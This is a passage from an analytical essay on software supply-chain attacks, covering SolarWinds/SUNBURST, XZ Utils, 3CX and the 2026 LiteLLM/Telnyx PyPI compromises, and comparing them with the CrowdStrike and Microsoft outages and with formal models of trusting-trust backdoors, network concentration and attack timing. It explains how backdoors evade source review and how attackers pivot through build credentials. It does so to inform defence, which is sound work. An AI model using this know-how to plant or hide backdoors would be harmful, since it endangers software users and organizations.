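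Luck also helped expose the LiteLLM malware. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) explains that a bug made the malware start copies of itself endlessly until the machine crashed. Without the bug, discovery might have taken longer. The Telnyx attack three days later partly tests this. PyPI received its first report after 1 hour 45 minutes, only 26 minutes longer than for LiteLLM. Researchers were by then watching for the same group, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that scanning and reporting can find crude malware quickly without a crash.

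XZ Utils is the most useful exception, because a patient attacker chose an open-source project. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to it and gained the right to publish releases. In February 2024 this person published a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. A crucial part of the backdoor's code was in the release files but not in the public repository, much as SUNSPOT left no malicious code in SolarWinds' repository.

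Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published the finding five weeks after the first backdoored release, before most widely used versions of Linux had adopted the backdoored code. Because the code was open, one engineer could trace the problem to its source without the vendor's help, which the Justice Department's investigators had been unable to do with Orion. Still, scanners and reviewers had missed the backdoor, and one that caused less delay might have lasted much longer.

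Whether an attack is discovered within hours or after months also affects what customers can do. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that refuses any version published in, for example, the last three days. It estimated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. A three-day delay would have protected all of those customers from the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx. It would not have stopped SUNBURST or the altered CCleaner, which stayed hidden for far longer. PyPI also points out that customers still need some security fixes immediately.

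### From one vendor to the next

CISA knew of no second vendor whose product the SVR had altered, but other attackers have gone from one vendor to another.

Mandiant traced the 3CX attack to an employee who had installed a stock-trading program on a personal computer. The program came from another vendor's website, and the same attackers had already put a backdoor in it. They stole the employee's login and worked their way to 3CX's build systems. Mandiant said it was the first time it had seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another.

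By 2026, attackers could move from one vendor to the next in days. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes a campaign that began on 19 March with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. The attackers then spread malware through npm, the main public library for JavaScript code, and tampered with a scanner from the security company Checkmarx. They compromised LiteLLM on 24 March and Telnyx on 27 March.

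Dholakia and Jaff explained how the attackers got from Trivy to LiteLLM. LiteLLM's automated release process ran Trivy to check for flaws and always accepted its latest version. Every step shared one environment, which also held the passwords for publishing LiteLLM. When the tampered version of Trivy ran, the attackers could copy those passwords and publish whatever they liked under LiteLLM's name. LiteLLM had given Trivy access to credentials it did not need, which is close to the mistake many of Orion's customers made.

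The attackers moved quickly partly because they cared little about being caught. Each theft gave them credentials for further projects, so they could lose access to one project and continue in the next. This leverage differs from the SVR's because its value depends on how quickly the attackers can use stolen credentials to break into the next project. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* (2026) mentions Shai-Hulud, a worm that automated this method by spreading through stolen developer credentials. The report links the worm to the theft of $8.5 million from cryptocurrency wallets.

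### How often it happens

The Atlantic Council's *Software Supply Chain Security* (2023) is the longest-running public collection of software supply chain attacks and disclosures. Its 2023 update contained 250 entries, of which 168 were attacks and 82 were disclosures (serious flaws reported before any known attack). The first edition, in 2020, had 82 attacks, and the 2021 update had 117. These totals are cumulative, and the first edition came from a manual search of public reports, so the growth may reflect more reporting after SolarWinds as well as more attacks.

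Only a minority of the 138 attacks and disclosures since 2010 that Herr and colleagues counted in March 2021 resemble SolarWinds. Attackers had hijacked software updates in 36 of them, not counting SolarWinds itself. In about 15 of those 36, they had access to a vendor's build or update systems, which comes to roughly three publicly known cases every two years. Researchers had attributed nearly half of the 15 to states. *Breaking Trust*, a conference presentation by Herr, Loomis and colleagues later that year (2021), put the share of attacks that hit updates at 25 percent and counted at least 32 attacks by states.

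The "hijacked" category is broad enough to include Flame, a spying program aimed mainly at the Middle East. Flame's operators forged a certificate so that their malware looked like a Windows update, but they never controlled Microsoft's update system. Flame exploited trust in a vendor without giving its operators the ready-made customer list that the SVR got from SolarWinds.

ENISA used a narrower definition and found 24 attacks between January 2020 and early July 2021. It counted only attacks that compromised both a supplier and a customer, so it left out malicious packages that criminals upload under misleading names. In 66 percent of the cases, the attackers targeted the supplier's code. Tampered updates account for at most that share, because attackers can alter or exploit code without touching an update, as they seem to have done at Kaseya.

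ENISA also forecast that 2021 would have four times as many attacks as 2020. It had found eight in 2020 and 16 in the first half of 2021, and assumed the second half would be like the first. It dated each case by when it was reported, and companies were checking their suppliers in early 2021 because of SolarWinds. I would not put much weight on the forecast.

ENISA also found that in 66 percent of the attacks, the supplier did not know or would not say how the attackers had got in. SolarWinds' failure to identify how the intruders got in is therefore normal.

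The most widely quoted figure is the least relevant here because it covers more than deliberate attacks through vendors. In May 2026, Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reported that third parties were involved in 48 percent of breaches, up 60 percent on the year before. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) explains that this includes attacks on companies that store a customer's data, attacks through a supplier's connection to the customer's network, and weaknesses in a supplier's software, so a breach could count because a company failed to fix a flaw in a product it had bought. Alex Pinto, who leads Verizon's research, told a webinar covered by ASIS International (2025) that the previous year's figure of 30 percent also included such flaws.

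Verizon's number is good evidence that organizations depend heavily on other companies for their security, but it does not measure how often intruders tamper with updates. Even one SolarWinds-style attack a year would be alarming, but it would barely change a percentage calculated from thousands of breaches.

More recent counts suggest that attacks on open-source packages have risen sharply. StepSecurity (2026), which sells protection against them, confirmed about one a month until February 2026, then 13 in March and six to ten in each of the next four months. The company has an incentive to find attacks, and a single group can cause several incidents, as happened in the March campaign, but the increase is still too large to dismiss. Most of these attacks probably resemble LiteLLM more than SolarWinds.

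### What nobody can count

Every count includes only attacks that somebody discovered and made public. The Atlantic Council's researchers call their collection a lower bound and a non-random sample, and draw no conclusions from it about how often attacks occur. They also warn that it neglects much of the developing world, where security companies do less research.

Undiscovered attacks are unlikely to resemble the known ones. Suppose that 20 operations begin on the same day, ten of them noisy, with a 50 percent chance of discovery each month, and ten quiet, with a 2 percent chance. After a year, defenders will almost certainly have found all ten noisy operations but only about two of the quiet ones. A researcher who studied those 12 cases would conclude that five in six such attacks are noisy, when the real share is half. The two quiet cases would have lasted less than a year, while the average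 quiet operation would run for about four years before discovery. These numbers are invented, but any difference in the chance of discovery will skew the record toward noisy operations and short durations.

A careful adversary may therefore be able to stay hidden for longer than the eight months SolarWinds' attackers managed. The quieter attacks were discovered when FireEye asked an employee about a second phone and Freund looked into a half-second delay. Either could easily have let the matter go, and the attack might then have stayed secret for longer.

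Some evidence suggests that there are not many undiscovered compromises of software vendors. After December 2020, software companies had good reason to inspect their build systems, and many of their customers were asking them to. If long-running compromises were common, these inspections should have uncovered several. But they could only find intruders who were still present or had left traces in surviving logs.

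The record is distorted in the opposite direction on success rates, which it overstates. In most famous cases, the attackers reached many customers. A company that finds an intruder before the next release has little reason to announce it, and ENISA's definition excludes such a case anyway. A few failures do become public. PCrisk's *Avast Reveals Second Attack Targeting CCleaner* describes a later attempt on CCleaner that Avast stopped. Nobody knows how many other attempts failed, so nobody can calculate the chance that an attempt on a vendor will succeed. It is also unclear whether the SVR tried other companies before SolarWinds.

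The number of victims can remain unknown even after an attack is discovered. In 2017 researchers at the security firm RSA exposed Kingslayer, an operation in which intruders had tampered with EvLog, a Canadian company's tool for reading Windows event logs. Its users were mostly system administrators, and the vendor had listed ten Western military organizations and 24 of the Fortune 500 among its customers. Herr and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was still unknown how many of these customers had been compromised, or whether some still were.

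## Comparison with accidental outages

Accidental outages of widely used products are much easier to count than attacks, because the victims notice at once. The closest accidental parallel to SolarWinds happened on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. CrowdStrike is the security firm that had analysed SolarWinds' build server three and a half years earlier. It is also a trusted vendor, and its main product, the Falcon sensor, has high privileges, as Orion did.

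### How a file of rules crashed Windows

The Falcon sensor monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can detect every program that starts and block malicious ones. An error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company updated its sensor in two ways. It released new versions of the sensor, which contained code, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent content files, which contained only rules for recognizing suspicious behaviour, to customers all at once so that it could respond quickly to new attack methods.

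A content file set off the crashes, but the underlying mistake was in the sensor's code and was almost five months old. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the sequence:

1. In February 2024 a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule with 21 inputs. The code that fed these rules supplied only 20.
2. CrowdStrike's tests, and the first rules it released in March and April, accepted any value for the 21st input. The sensor therefore never looked for it, and everything worked.
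3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value for the 21st input. The program that checks content before release assumed that 21 inputs would be there and passed the rule.
4. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. Windows could not recover from that error in the kernel, so it crashed.

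CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, so only machines that were online during those 78 minutes received it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated their number at 8.5 million, less than one percent of all Windows machines, and attributed the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's popularity with companies that run critical services. The file went out just after midnight in New York, and would probably have reached more American office computers at noon.

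Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that already had it. GeekWire reported that the usual fix was to start each machine in safe mode, a limited version of Windows, and delete the file. By 29 July, ten days after the failure, CrowdStrike counted about 99 percent as many working sensors as before. The number normally varies by about one percent from week to week, so recovery was essentially complete.

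The most widely quoted estimate of the damage is in Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). The figure covers direct losses at the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, published it five days after the failure, when some machines were still down, so it was partly a forecast. Of the 125 companies counted as having losses, the six airlines together lost about $860 million, while manufacturers, the largest sector by revenue, lost $36 million.

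### Two cloud outages of 2026

On 12 November 2026, many organizations lost access to Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, for almost 24 hours. In *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026), Deutscher put the number of users without email at 450 million. The shipping company Maersk and the stock exchange operator Euronext reported communication problems, and some US courts postponed cases, according to her earlier article, *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (2026).

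A defect in the servers that route traffic to Exchange Online caused the outage. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft had introduced the defect with an update in July. The update had passed load tests on weaker hardware, where the defect caused less trouble, and then ran worldwide for more than three months without problems.

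Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to three conditions that coincided in November: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Each server that stopped responding passed its traffic to a healthy one, which then failed in the same way. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change that was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update.

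Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a smaller failure in February. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a clean-up program that treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. The program withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, a quarter of those Cloudflare managed under one service. The disruption lasted six hours.

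### Six differences from SolarWinds

| | CrowdStrike failure | SolarWinds compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Anyone with a recent Windows sensor who was online during the 78 minutes | The small share of Orion customers whom the SVR chose |
| When it shows | Within minutes | After more than eight months |
| Does the harm adapt to the response? | No | Yes: the intruders changed servers, tools and credentials |
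| Does it stop when the vendor fixes the fault? | New crashes stop, and each machine needs one repair | No: intruders with stolen credentials no longer need Orion |
| Do victims know? | Yes, though perhaps not the cause | Usually not until someone tells them |
| Kind of loss | Working time and revenue | Secrets, and the cost of the clean-up |

Nobody chose the victims of the CrowdStrike outage, but they were not a random sample of computer owners, because who was affected depended partly on who CrowdStrike's customers were. All the airlines in the Fortune 500 suffered losses, as did about three quarters of the health and banking companies. Theories that contrast random with targeted failure therefore fit this case imperfectly.

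The Microsoft outage did not adapt to repairs, although they could trigger further failures. When engineers brought servers back, waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. This happened the same way every time, so engineers who understood the mechanism could plan for it. The SVR, by contrast, could change its methods once it saw what defenders were doing, and it may have been reading their email.

An outage can also leave victims unsure whom to blame. Haranas cites an analysis by the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, which found that customers might not have recognized Cloudflare as the source of their trouble. But they knew something had broken and had good reason to keep looking for the cause. The Justice Department had much less reason to keep investigating its trial server, which still worked.

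### Why the usual remedies do little against a quiet intruder

Backups replace lost or damaged data. The SVR mostly copied email and left the originals in place, so its victims had little to restore. Restoring an Orion server from a backup made after the tampered update would also bring back the SUNBURST backdoor.

Fast restoration can also help the intruder. Restarting a machine is often a sensible first step in an outage, but at the think tank that Volexity investigated, restarts had wiped the evidence in the machines' memory before the investigators arrived. Repairing one machine quickly may warn an intruder who controls several others.

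A spare server is no safer than the original if it runs the same software. A second Orion server with the same update would have had the same backdoor. Identical spares can also share a defect in an accidental outage, as Microsoft found when traffic moved from one failing server to the next.

### Staged rollout against a two-week dormancy

In a staged rollout, a vendor releases an update to a small group, watches for trouble, and then widens the release. CrowdStrike adopted this method for content files after its July 2024 outage, and now waits between groups to check for crashes, false alarms and slow performance. If the faulty file had first gone to one percent of the 8.5 million machines it crashed, CrowdStrike could have stopped the release after about 85,000 crashes.

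If SolarWinds had released each Orion update first to its own staff, then to 180 customers (one percent of the eventual 18,000 downloaders), and then to everyone else, SUNBURST would have been much harder to catch than an accidental fault.

- **SolarWinds' staff** would have seen nothing, however long they waited, because SUNBURST did not run on networks whose names suggested SolarWinds.
- **After one week** with the 180 customers, the backdoor would still have been in its two-week dormancy.
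- **After four weeks**, it would have been active at many of the 180 and looking up the intruders' domain. But it did not crash or slow Orion, so the measurements that CrowdStrike now takes would have shown a healthy update.

Waiting longer therefore helps only if someone also watches for unfamiliar network traffic. The Justice Department's trial of Orion came close to testing this, and even there nobody traced the odd traffic to the update. A vendor that saw the same traffic at several early customers would have had better evidence, but it would still have needed to suspect its own build system.

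The intruders could also have set SUNBURST to wait six weeks if they had known that SolarWinds waited four. This would have delayed them by about a month.

A staged rollout would have reduced the damage from CrowdStrike's file, which did its harm on arrival, but it would not have limited a sudden act of sabotage through the SolarWinds backdoor. A backdoor can lie dormant, and by the time the attacker activates it, the update may have passed every stage and be on every customer's server.

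Accidental faults also sometimes go undetected during a staged rollout. Microsoft's defect needed an unusual combination of load and lost capacity, which took more than three months to occur. CrowdStrike's missing input had already passed through the staged release of the sensor because no rule yet depended on it. A staged rollout catches faults that cause noticeable problems before it ends. Most accidental faults probably do, because nobody designed them to stay hidden.

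### Measures that help with both

Giving a product fewer privileges limits the damage it can do by mistake and what an intruder gains by controlling it. If more of the Falcon sensor ran outside the kernel, an error in that part would be more likely to stop only the sensor. CrowdStrike moves functions out of the kernel as Windows allows, but the company wrote in its analysis that much work remained before a strong security product could do without a kernel component. For Orion, the equivalent would have been fewer stored passwords and less access to other machines.

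The ability to work without the product may be the most useful preparation. A hospital that can run on paper for a day loses less in an outage. The same ability lets an owner switch off a system on suspicion alone. Federal agencies could disconnect Orion the day CISA told them to, partly because their email and public services did not depend on it. The federal courts, by contrast, kept a breached filing system running while they built a replacement.

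Organizations that have practiced rebuilding machines from clean copies can end an outage sooner and remove an intruder more easily. To remove an intruder, the copies need to predate the intrusion, and last week's backup may not. Rebuilding alone would not have been enough for the SVR's main victims, who also had to replace passwords, certificates and cloud credentials.

Using different suppliers helps with both problems but costs more. An organization that leaves a shared service avoids the shared failure but has to do more of its own security work. Organizations that ran Exchange on their own servers kept their email in November 2026, but they have to install their own security fixes, and attackers exploited flaws in such servers in early 2021.

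Letting customers choose when to update has a more mixed record. CrowdStrike now lets customers decide when and where to install its content files, which would help if another file were faulty. Against SUNBURST, this control would have protected only customers who delayed updating for months or happened to skip the tampered versions.

### Where accident and attack overlap

Accidents and attacks are harder to tell apart in practice than in the table, because officials may not know on the first day of an outage which they face. In the same week as the Microsoft failure, a router problem disrupted US air traffic control and led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. Deutscher reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said officials had "looked very closely" at the week's outages and ruled out cyberattacks. A saboteur who controlled a vendor could try to gain some time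 by making an attack look like a bug, though the vendor's engineers would be examining the code within hours.

Defending against attackers can also cause accidental outages. Clayton linked the outages to companies patching flaws on a much larger scale, now that AI models find so many. That is plausible, but the Microsoft case is only weak evidence for it, since tests on the wrong hardware suggest poor testing more than haste. Still, CISA's three-day deadline for the most serious flaws leaves agencies little time to check whether a fix will break something.

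A more serious objection is that an accident shows how much disruption someone could cause deliberately through the same channel. This is true of the CrowdStrike outage, which probably understates the possible disruption. The faulty file left customers' data intact, arrived at night in America, and came from a vendor that was trying to help. Someone who controlled that vendor could choose the hour and erase data.

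CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) argued that an attacker could not have used the bug to run code or gain higher privileges. But an intruder in CrowdStrike's build system would not need the bug. They could add code to the sensor itself, as the SVR did with Orion, although the staged release of new sensor versions would slow the code's spread.

The CrowdStrike figures are a much weaker guide to Orion. The White House counted 16,000 exposed systems, about one for every 500 machines that CrowdStrike crashed. If all the Orion servers had stopped at once, administrators would have lost their view of their networks, but check-in desks and email would have kept working. To cause disruption on the scale of July 2024, the SVR would have had to use Orion's stored passwords against other equipment at thousands of customers. That would have required a lot of manual work or malware that spread by itself,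 as NotPetya did.

### Which cost more

Estimates of the losses measure different things, and only some of them are comparable.

| Event | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike failure | $5.4 billion | Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft |
| CrowdStrike failure | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Insured losses |
| Microsoft 365 outage, 2026 | Under $100 million to $700 million | Insured losses worldwide |
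| NotPetya | Over $10 billion | Total damage |
| SolarWinds compromise | No White House estimate | |

The insured-loss figure for CrowdStrike comes from the risk analysts CyberCube, quoted in CIO Dive. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) collects the estimates for Microsoft, of which CyberCube's was the lowest. Insurance covers only part of the damage. Parametrix expected insurers to pay 10 to 20 percent of the Fortune 500's CrowdStrike losses, and many policies pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours of an outage.

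CyberCube estimated that the Microsoft outage cost insurers less than the CrowdStrike failure, though the outage affected some 450 million people. It noted that workarounds were widely available. Someone without email can telephone, but an airline whose computers will not start may have to cancel flights. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to how much disruption a vendor's failure can cause.

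For SolarWinds to match $5.4 billion, each of the roughly 109 agencies and companies that the White House counted would have had to lose about $50 million. That is more than the $44 million that Parametrix estimated for the average affected Fortune 500 company, and the SVR did not stop its victims from working. Many other customers had to check their systems, but if all 18,000 had spent $50,000 each, for a total of $900 million, the 109 would still have needed to lose about $41 million each. The $650 million that Congress gave CISA afterwards, only part of which can fairly be counted as a cost of SolarWinds, is about an eighth of the $5.4 billion.

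These calculations are rough, but they support the claim that the accident caused more immediate economic loss. The real gap is probably wider, because the $5.4 billion figure leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and almost everyone outside the United States.

The harm from the stolen information is harder to price, and nobody has put a dollar value on what Russia learned about US sanctions plans or counter-intelligence investigations. Some of the harm may have come years later. For example, an investigation may have failed because its target knew about it, and the investigators may never have learned why.

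## Formal models of trust, concentration and timing

The known cases are too few to show what would have happened if the SVR had used thousands of its backdoors, or had held them back for a war. Models can address such questions by varying one factor, such as the number of victims, and holding the rest fixed. Most of the models relevant to SolarWinds predate the attack, and each leaves out something that mattered in it.

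### A backdoor that no source code contains

A compiler is itself a program, and programmers usually compile it with an earlier version of the same compiler. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, used this circularity to build a backdoor that a reader of the source code could never find:

1. Add code to the compiler that recognizes the login program of the Unix operating system and makes it accept a secret password for any user.
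2. Add more code that recognizes the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into it.
3. Compile this altered compiler once and install it.
4. Delete both additions from the source.

The source is now clean, but the installed compiler puts the additions back whenever it compiles a new version of itself. Thompson assumes that the attacker can install one altered compiler, everyone afterwards builds with it or its descendants, and nobody studies the finished programs closely. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The same trick would work in other tools and even in a processor's built-in instructions, where it would be harder to detect.

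SUNSPOT was cruder than Thompson's backdoor, which survives every rebuild that uses the altered compiler. SUNSPOT did not alter the compiler and could not reproduce itself, so it would have disappeared if SolarWinds had replaced the build server with a clean one. Reviewing Orion's source code still would not have revealed the backdoor that SUNSPOT inserted, so an attacker can defeat source review with much less ingenuity than Thompson needed.

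### Checking one compiler with another

Thompson's conclusion is too strong, because it is possible to check a compiler without having written it. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, set out a test that needs a second, unrelated compiler. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler supposedly compiled itself, the test has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler.
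2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare this second result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The program from step 1 should behave the same way as the suspect compiler because it has the same source, although its machine instructions will differ because a different compiler produced them. Given the same input, it should therefore produce the same output, so step 2 should yield an exact copy of the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler contains a backdoor that its source does not, the output of step 2 will differ from it.

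Wheeler proved this formally and tried the test on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate backdoor. The proof assumes that the unrelated compiler handles the same language correctly, that the suspect compiler's source describes a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and that the comparison is trustworthy. The unrelated compiler may even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect this compilation.

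Applied literally at SolarWinds, Wheeler's test would have cleared the compiler, which was genuine. But the principle behind the test still applies: to avoid detection, an attacker has to corrupt two unrelated systems in matching ways. Comparing independent builds of Orion would have forced the SVR to do that. Wheeler also says that a match shows only that a program corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

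Two of Wheeler's remarks about attackers fit the SVR closely. Wheeler notes that a backdoor triggered by a particular piece of source code stops working when that code changes, and that an attacker can guard against this by preparing several triggers. SUNSPOT had only one trigger, tied to one version of one file. Wheeler also expected attackers to corrupt only a few important compilers, because each additional one raises the risk of discovery.

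### Networks that survive accidents but not attacks

How much an attacker gains by compromising a vendor depends partly on how unevenly customers are spread among vendors. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compares networks in which every point has about the same number of links with scale-free networks, in which most points have one or two links and a few hubs have many. Scale-free networks arise when new points tend to link to points that already have many links, much as companies prefer software that other companies use.

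The researchers removed points from a network, either at random or starting with the best connected. They measured how much the average shortest path between two points lengthened, and when the network broke into small pieces.

| Network | Random removal | Removal of the best connected |
|---|---|---|
| Even links (10,000 points) | Paths lengthen steadily; breaks up at about 28 percent removed | Much the same |
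| Scale-free (10,000 points) | No change in paths at 5 percent removed, and no sudden break-up | Paths double at 5 percent; breaks up at about 18 percent |
| The internet of the time (6,209 points) | No change in paths at 2.5 percent removed | Paths more than triple at 2.5 percent; breaks up at about 3 percent |

For software vendors, this result is good evidence that concentration makes a system vulnerable to attack but weaker evidence that it makes the system safe from accidents, though people often cite it for both claims. In the model, every point is equally likely to fail, so an accident almost never strikes one of the few hubs. Real vendors introduce faults by changing their products, and a large vendor changes its products at least as often as a small one, so accidents can strike hubs too, as the CrowdStrike failure did.

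The model also assumes that the attacker knows where the hubs are. That is realistic here, because SolarWinds advertised its customers. According to *Russia's SolarWinds Attack* (Schneier, 2020), a customer list that the company later removed from its website included 425 of the 500 largest US companies and all five branches of the armed forces, though not all of them necessarily used Orion.

A more serious mismatch is that the attacker in the model destroys hubs, while the SVR needed SolarWinds to keep working. Spying leaves every path intact, so by the paper's measures the SolarWinds compromise did no damage. The paper's illustration of two 130-point networks is more useful for measuring leverage. The five best-connected points had direct links to 27 percent of the even network and more than 60 percent of the scale-free one, so an intruder who quietly took over the five hubs in the scale-free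 network would have direct links to most of it.

### Monoculture

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made a similar argument about Microsoft Windows, which then had 94 percent of the US consumer market. They assumed that computers running the same software have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one will work on nearly all. They therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. A trade association that had long opposed Microsoft published the report, but the reasoning does not depend on the publisher.

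As a hypothetical example of what such a limit would achieve against a compromised vendor, suppose that 100 agencies need monitoring software and that each vendor independently has a 2 percent chance of being compromised in a year.

- **One vendor for all 100 agencies:** there is a 2 percent chance that all 100 are exposed.
- **Two vendors with 50 agencies each:** there is a 0.04 percent chance that all 100 are exposed, and a 3.92 percent chance that exactly 50 are.

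The average number of exposed agencies is two a year in both cases. The limit makes a total compromise fifty times less likely but a compromise of some kind almost twice as likely. That trade-off would be worthwhile against a saboteur who wants to stop the whole government at once, but it helps much less against a spy who would be happy with any 50 agencies. The SVR actively used fewer than 100 of up to 18,000 downloads. If Orion had had half as many customers, the SVR would still have had about 90 times as many openings as it used, though it would have lost some of its preferred targets.

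Geer and colleagues thought an attack could threaten a whole society only if it hit something unique and indispensable or spread uncontrollably from machine to machine. SUNBURST did neither. SolarWinds delivered it directly to each customer through its update system. Such a system can make a monoculture dangerous without a worm, and it leaves the attacker in control of what happens next.

### When to use a hidden capability

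An attacker with a secret way into a system has to decide whether to use it now, and risk losing it, or save it for a more important occasion and risk that the owner closes it in the meantime. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice with four quantities:

- **Stealth (S)** is the probability that the capability will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
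- **Persistence (P)** is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker leaves it alone.
- **The stakes (s)** are what the attacker would gain by using it now. The attacker knows today's stakes, but knows only the odds of each level in future years.
- **The threshold (T)** is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker will use it.

Let G(T) be the average gain on the occasions when the attacker does use the capability, and let w be a discount for having to wait a year. The value of the capability, V, is then:

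V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

The first part covers years when the stakes are high enough. The attacker takes the gain and keeps the capability with probability S. The second part covers the other years, when the attacker waits and keeps it with probability P. Solving for V gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose, for example, that a die roll sets the stakes each year, so each level from 1 to 6 is equally likely. Let w be 0.9, P 0.8 and S 0.4. An attacker with a threshold of 3 acts in four years out of six and gains an average of 4.5 each time, so the top of the fraction is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3. The bottom is (1 − 0.72) + 4/6 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.52. The value is therefore 3 / 0.52 = 5.77.

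| Threshold | Chance of use in a year | Average gain when used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always use it) | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 83% | 4 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | **5.77** |
| 4 | 50% | 5 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 17% | 6 | 2.94 |

The best threshold is 3, but 2 is almost as good. Waiting only for the greatest occasion would lose half the value, because the owner will probably have fixed the vulnerability before that occasion comes.

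Axelrod and Iliev found that low stealth, high persistence, and rare events with very large stakes favor waiting to use a capability. In their worked example, raising stealth from 0.4 to 0.7 makes it best to use the capability every year. If stealth stays at 0.4 but the six levels of stakes are changed to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the attacker should wait for stakes of at least 8.

The model fits SolarWinds well if spying and sabotage count as different uses of the same backdoor. Reading email quietly had high stealth, so there was little reason to delay. Sabotage would have had almost no stealth, since defenders needed only two days to disable the remaining copies of SUNBURST once they knew about it. With zero stealth and the doubling stakes, the best policy is to wait until the stakes are 16 or more, which happens in a third of years. The SVR spied at once and never sabotaged anything, which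 matches the best policy in the model for a year without a major crisis.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a service that never considered sabotage would have behaved the same way. Axelrod and Iliev have a similar problem with their own case histories, where they mostly inferred stealth and persistence after the event. They do cite one useful benchmark, an average of 312 days for attacks that used previously unknown flaws, which implies a stealth of about 0.3 if the risk of discovery is constant. SUNBURST lasted 264 days from the first signed file to FireEye's announcement, so it was not unusually durable by that standard.

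The paper also warns defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low. The SVR's restraint in 2020 is therefore poor evidence of what the same officers would do with the same access during a war.

Persistence is hard to apply to a backdoor in a commercial product. Unused copies of SUNBURST were still looking up the intruders' domain, and customers who moved to a later, clean version of Orion would have overwritten the file, so the access was decaying whether or not anyone used it. The model also treats the capability as a single item that the attacker either uses or does not, but the SVR had to decide how many of its thousands of openings to use.

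### How many networks an intruder can use quietly

A simple calculation with invented inputs shows how the number of victims affects the chance of staying hidden. Suppose that for each network in active use, there is a 0.4 percent chance per month that someone notices something wrong, and that defenders trace one sighting in four to the vendor, as happened with the four known sightings of the Orion backdoor. The monthly risk of exposure is then 0.1 percent per network. One exposure ends the whole operation, because every customer has the same tampered file. If the networks are independent, the chance of staying hidden is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of networks times the number of months.

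| Networks in active use | Months | Calculation | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 0.999^900 | About 41 percent |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.999^1,000 | About 37 percent |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.999^9,000 | About 0.01 percent |
| 18,000 | 1 | 0.999^18,000 | About 0.0000015 percent (a probability of 0.000000015) |

The operation has a reasonable chance of lasting as long as the real one did with 100 networks, but would last less than two days on average with all 18,000. For 100 networks, the inputs imply 3.6 sightings in nine months. That is close to the four on record, but it does not confirm the inputs, because other organizations may have seen something and never mentioned it.

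An intruder on these terms has an average of about 1,000 network-months before exposure, whether that means 100 networks for ten months or 1,000 for one. Using more networks shortens the time over which the intruder collects the expected total but does not reduce it. A month in a window maker's network counts as much toward that total as a month in the Treasury's, so the intruder gains by choosing the networks that are worth far more than others.

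Taken literally, this would mean spying on only the most valuable network for about 83 years. Intelligence services need information sooner, and software does not stay in use that long, so in practice the services would choose more than one target.

Sharing alerts considerably reduces the operation's chance of survival. Suppose that organizations report every unexplained problem with a product to a common body, which investigates properly as soon as it has two reports. The operation now survives nine months in 100 networks only if nobody notices anything, or if there is exactly one sighting and nobody traces it. The chance of that is about 10 percent, down from 41 percent. If the common body could trace every sighting from a single report, the chance would fall to 0.996^900, or less than 3 percent. In both cases the improvement comes entirely from sharing reports, because customers are no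 better at noticing intruders than before.

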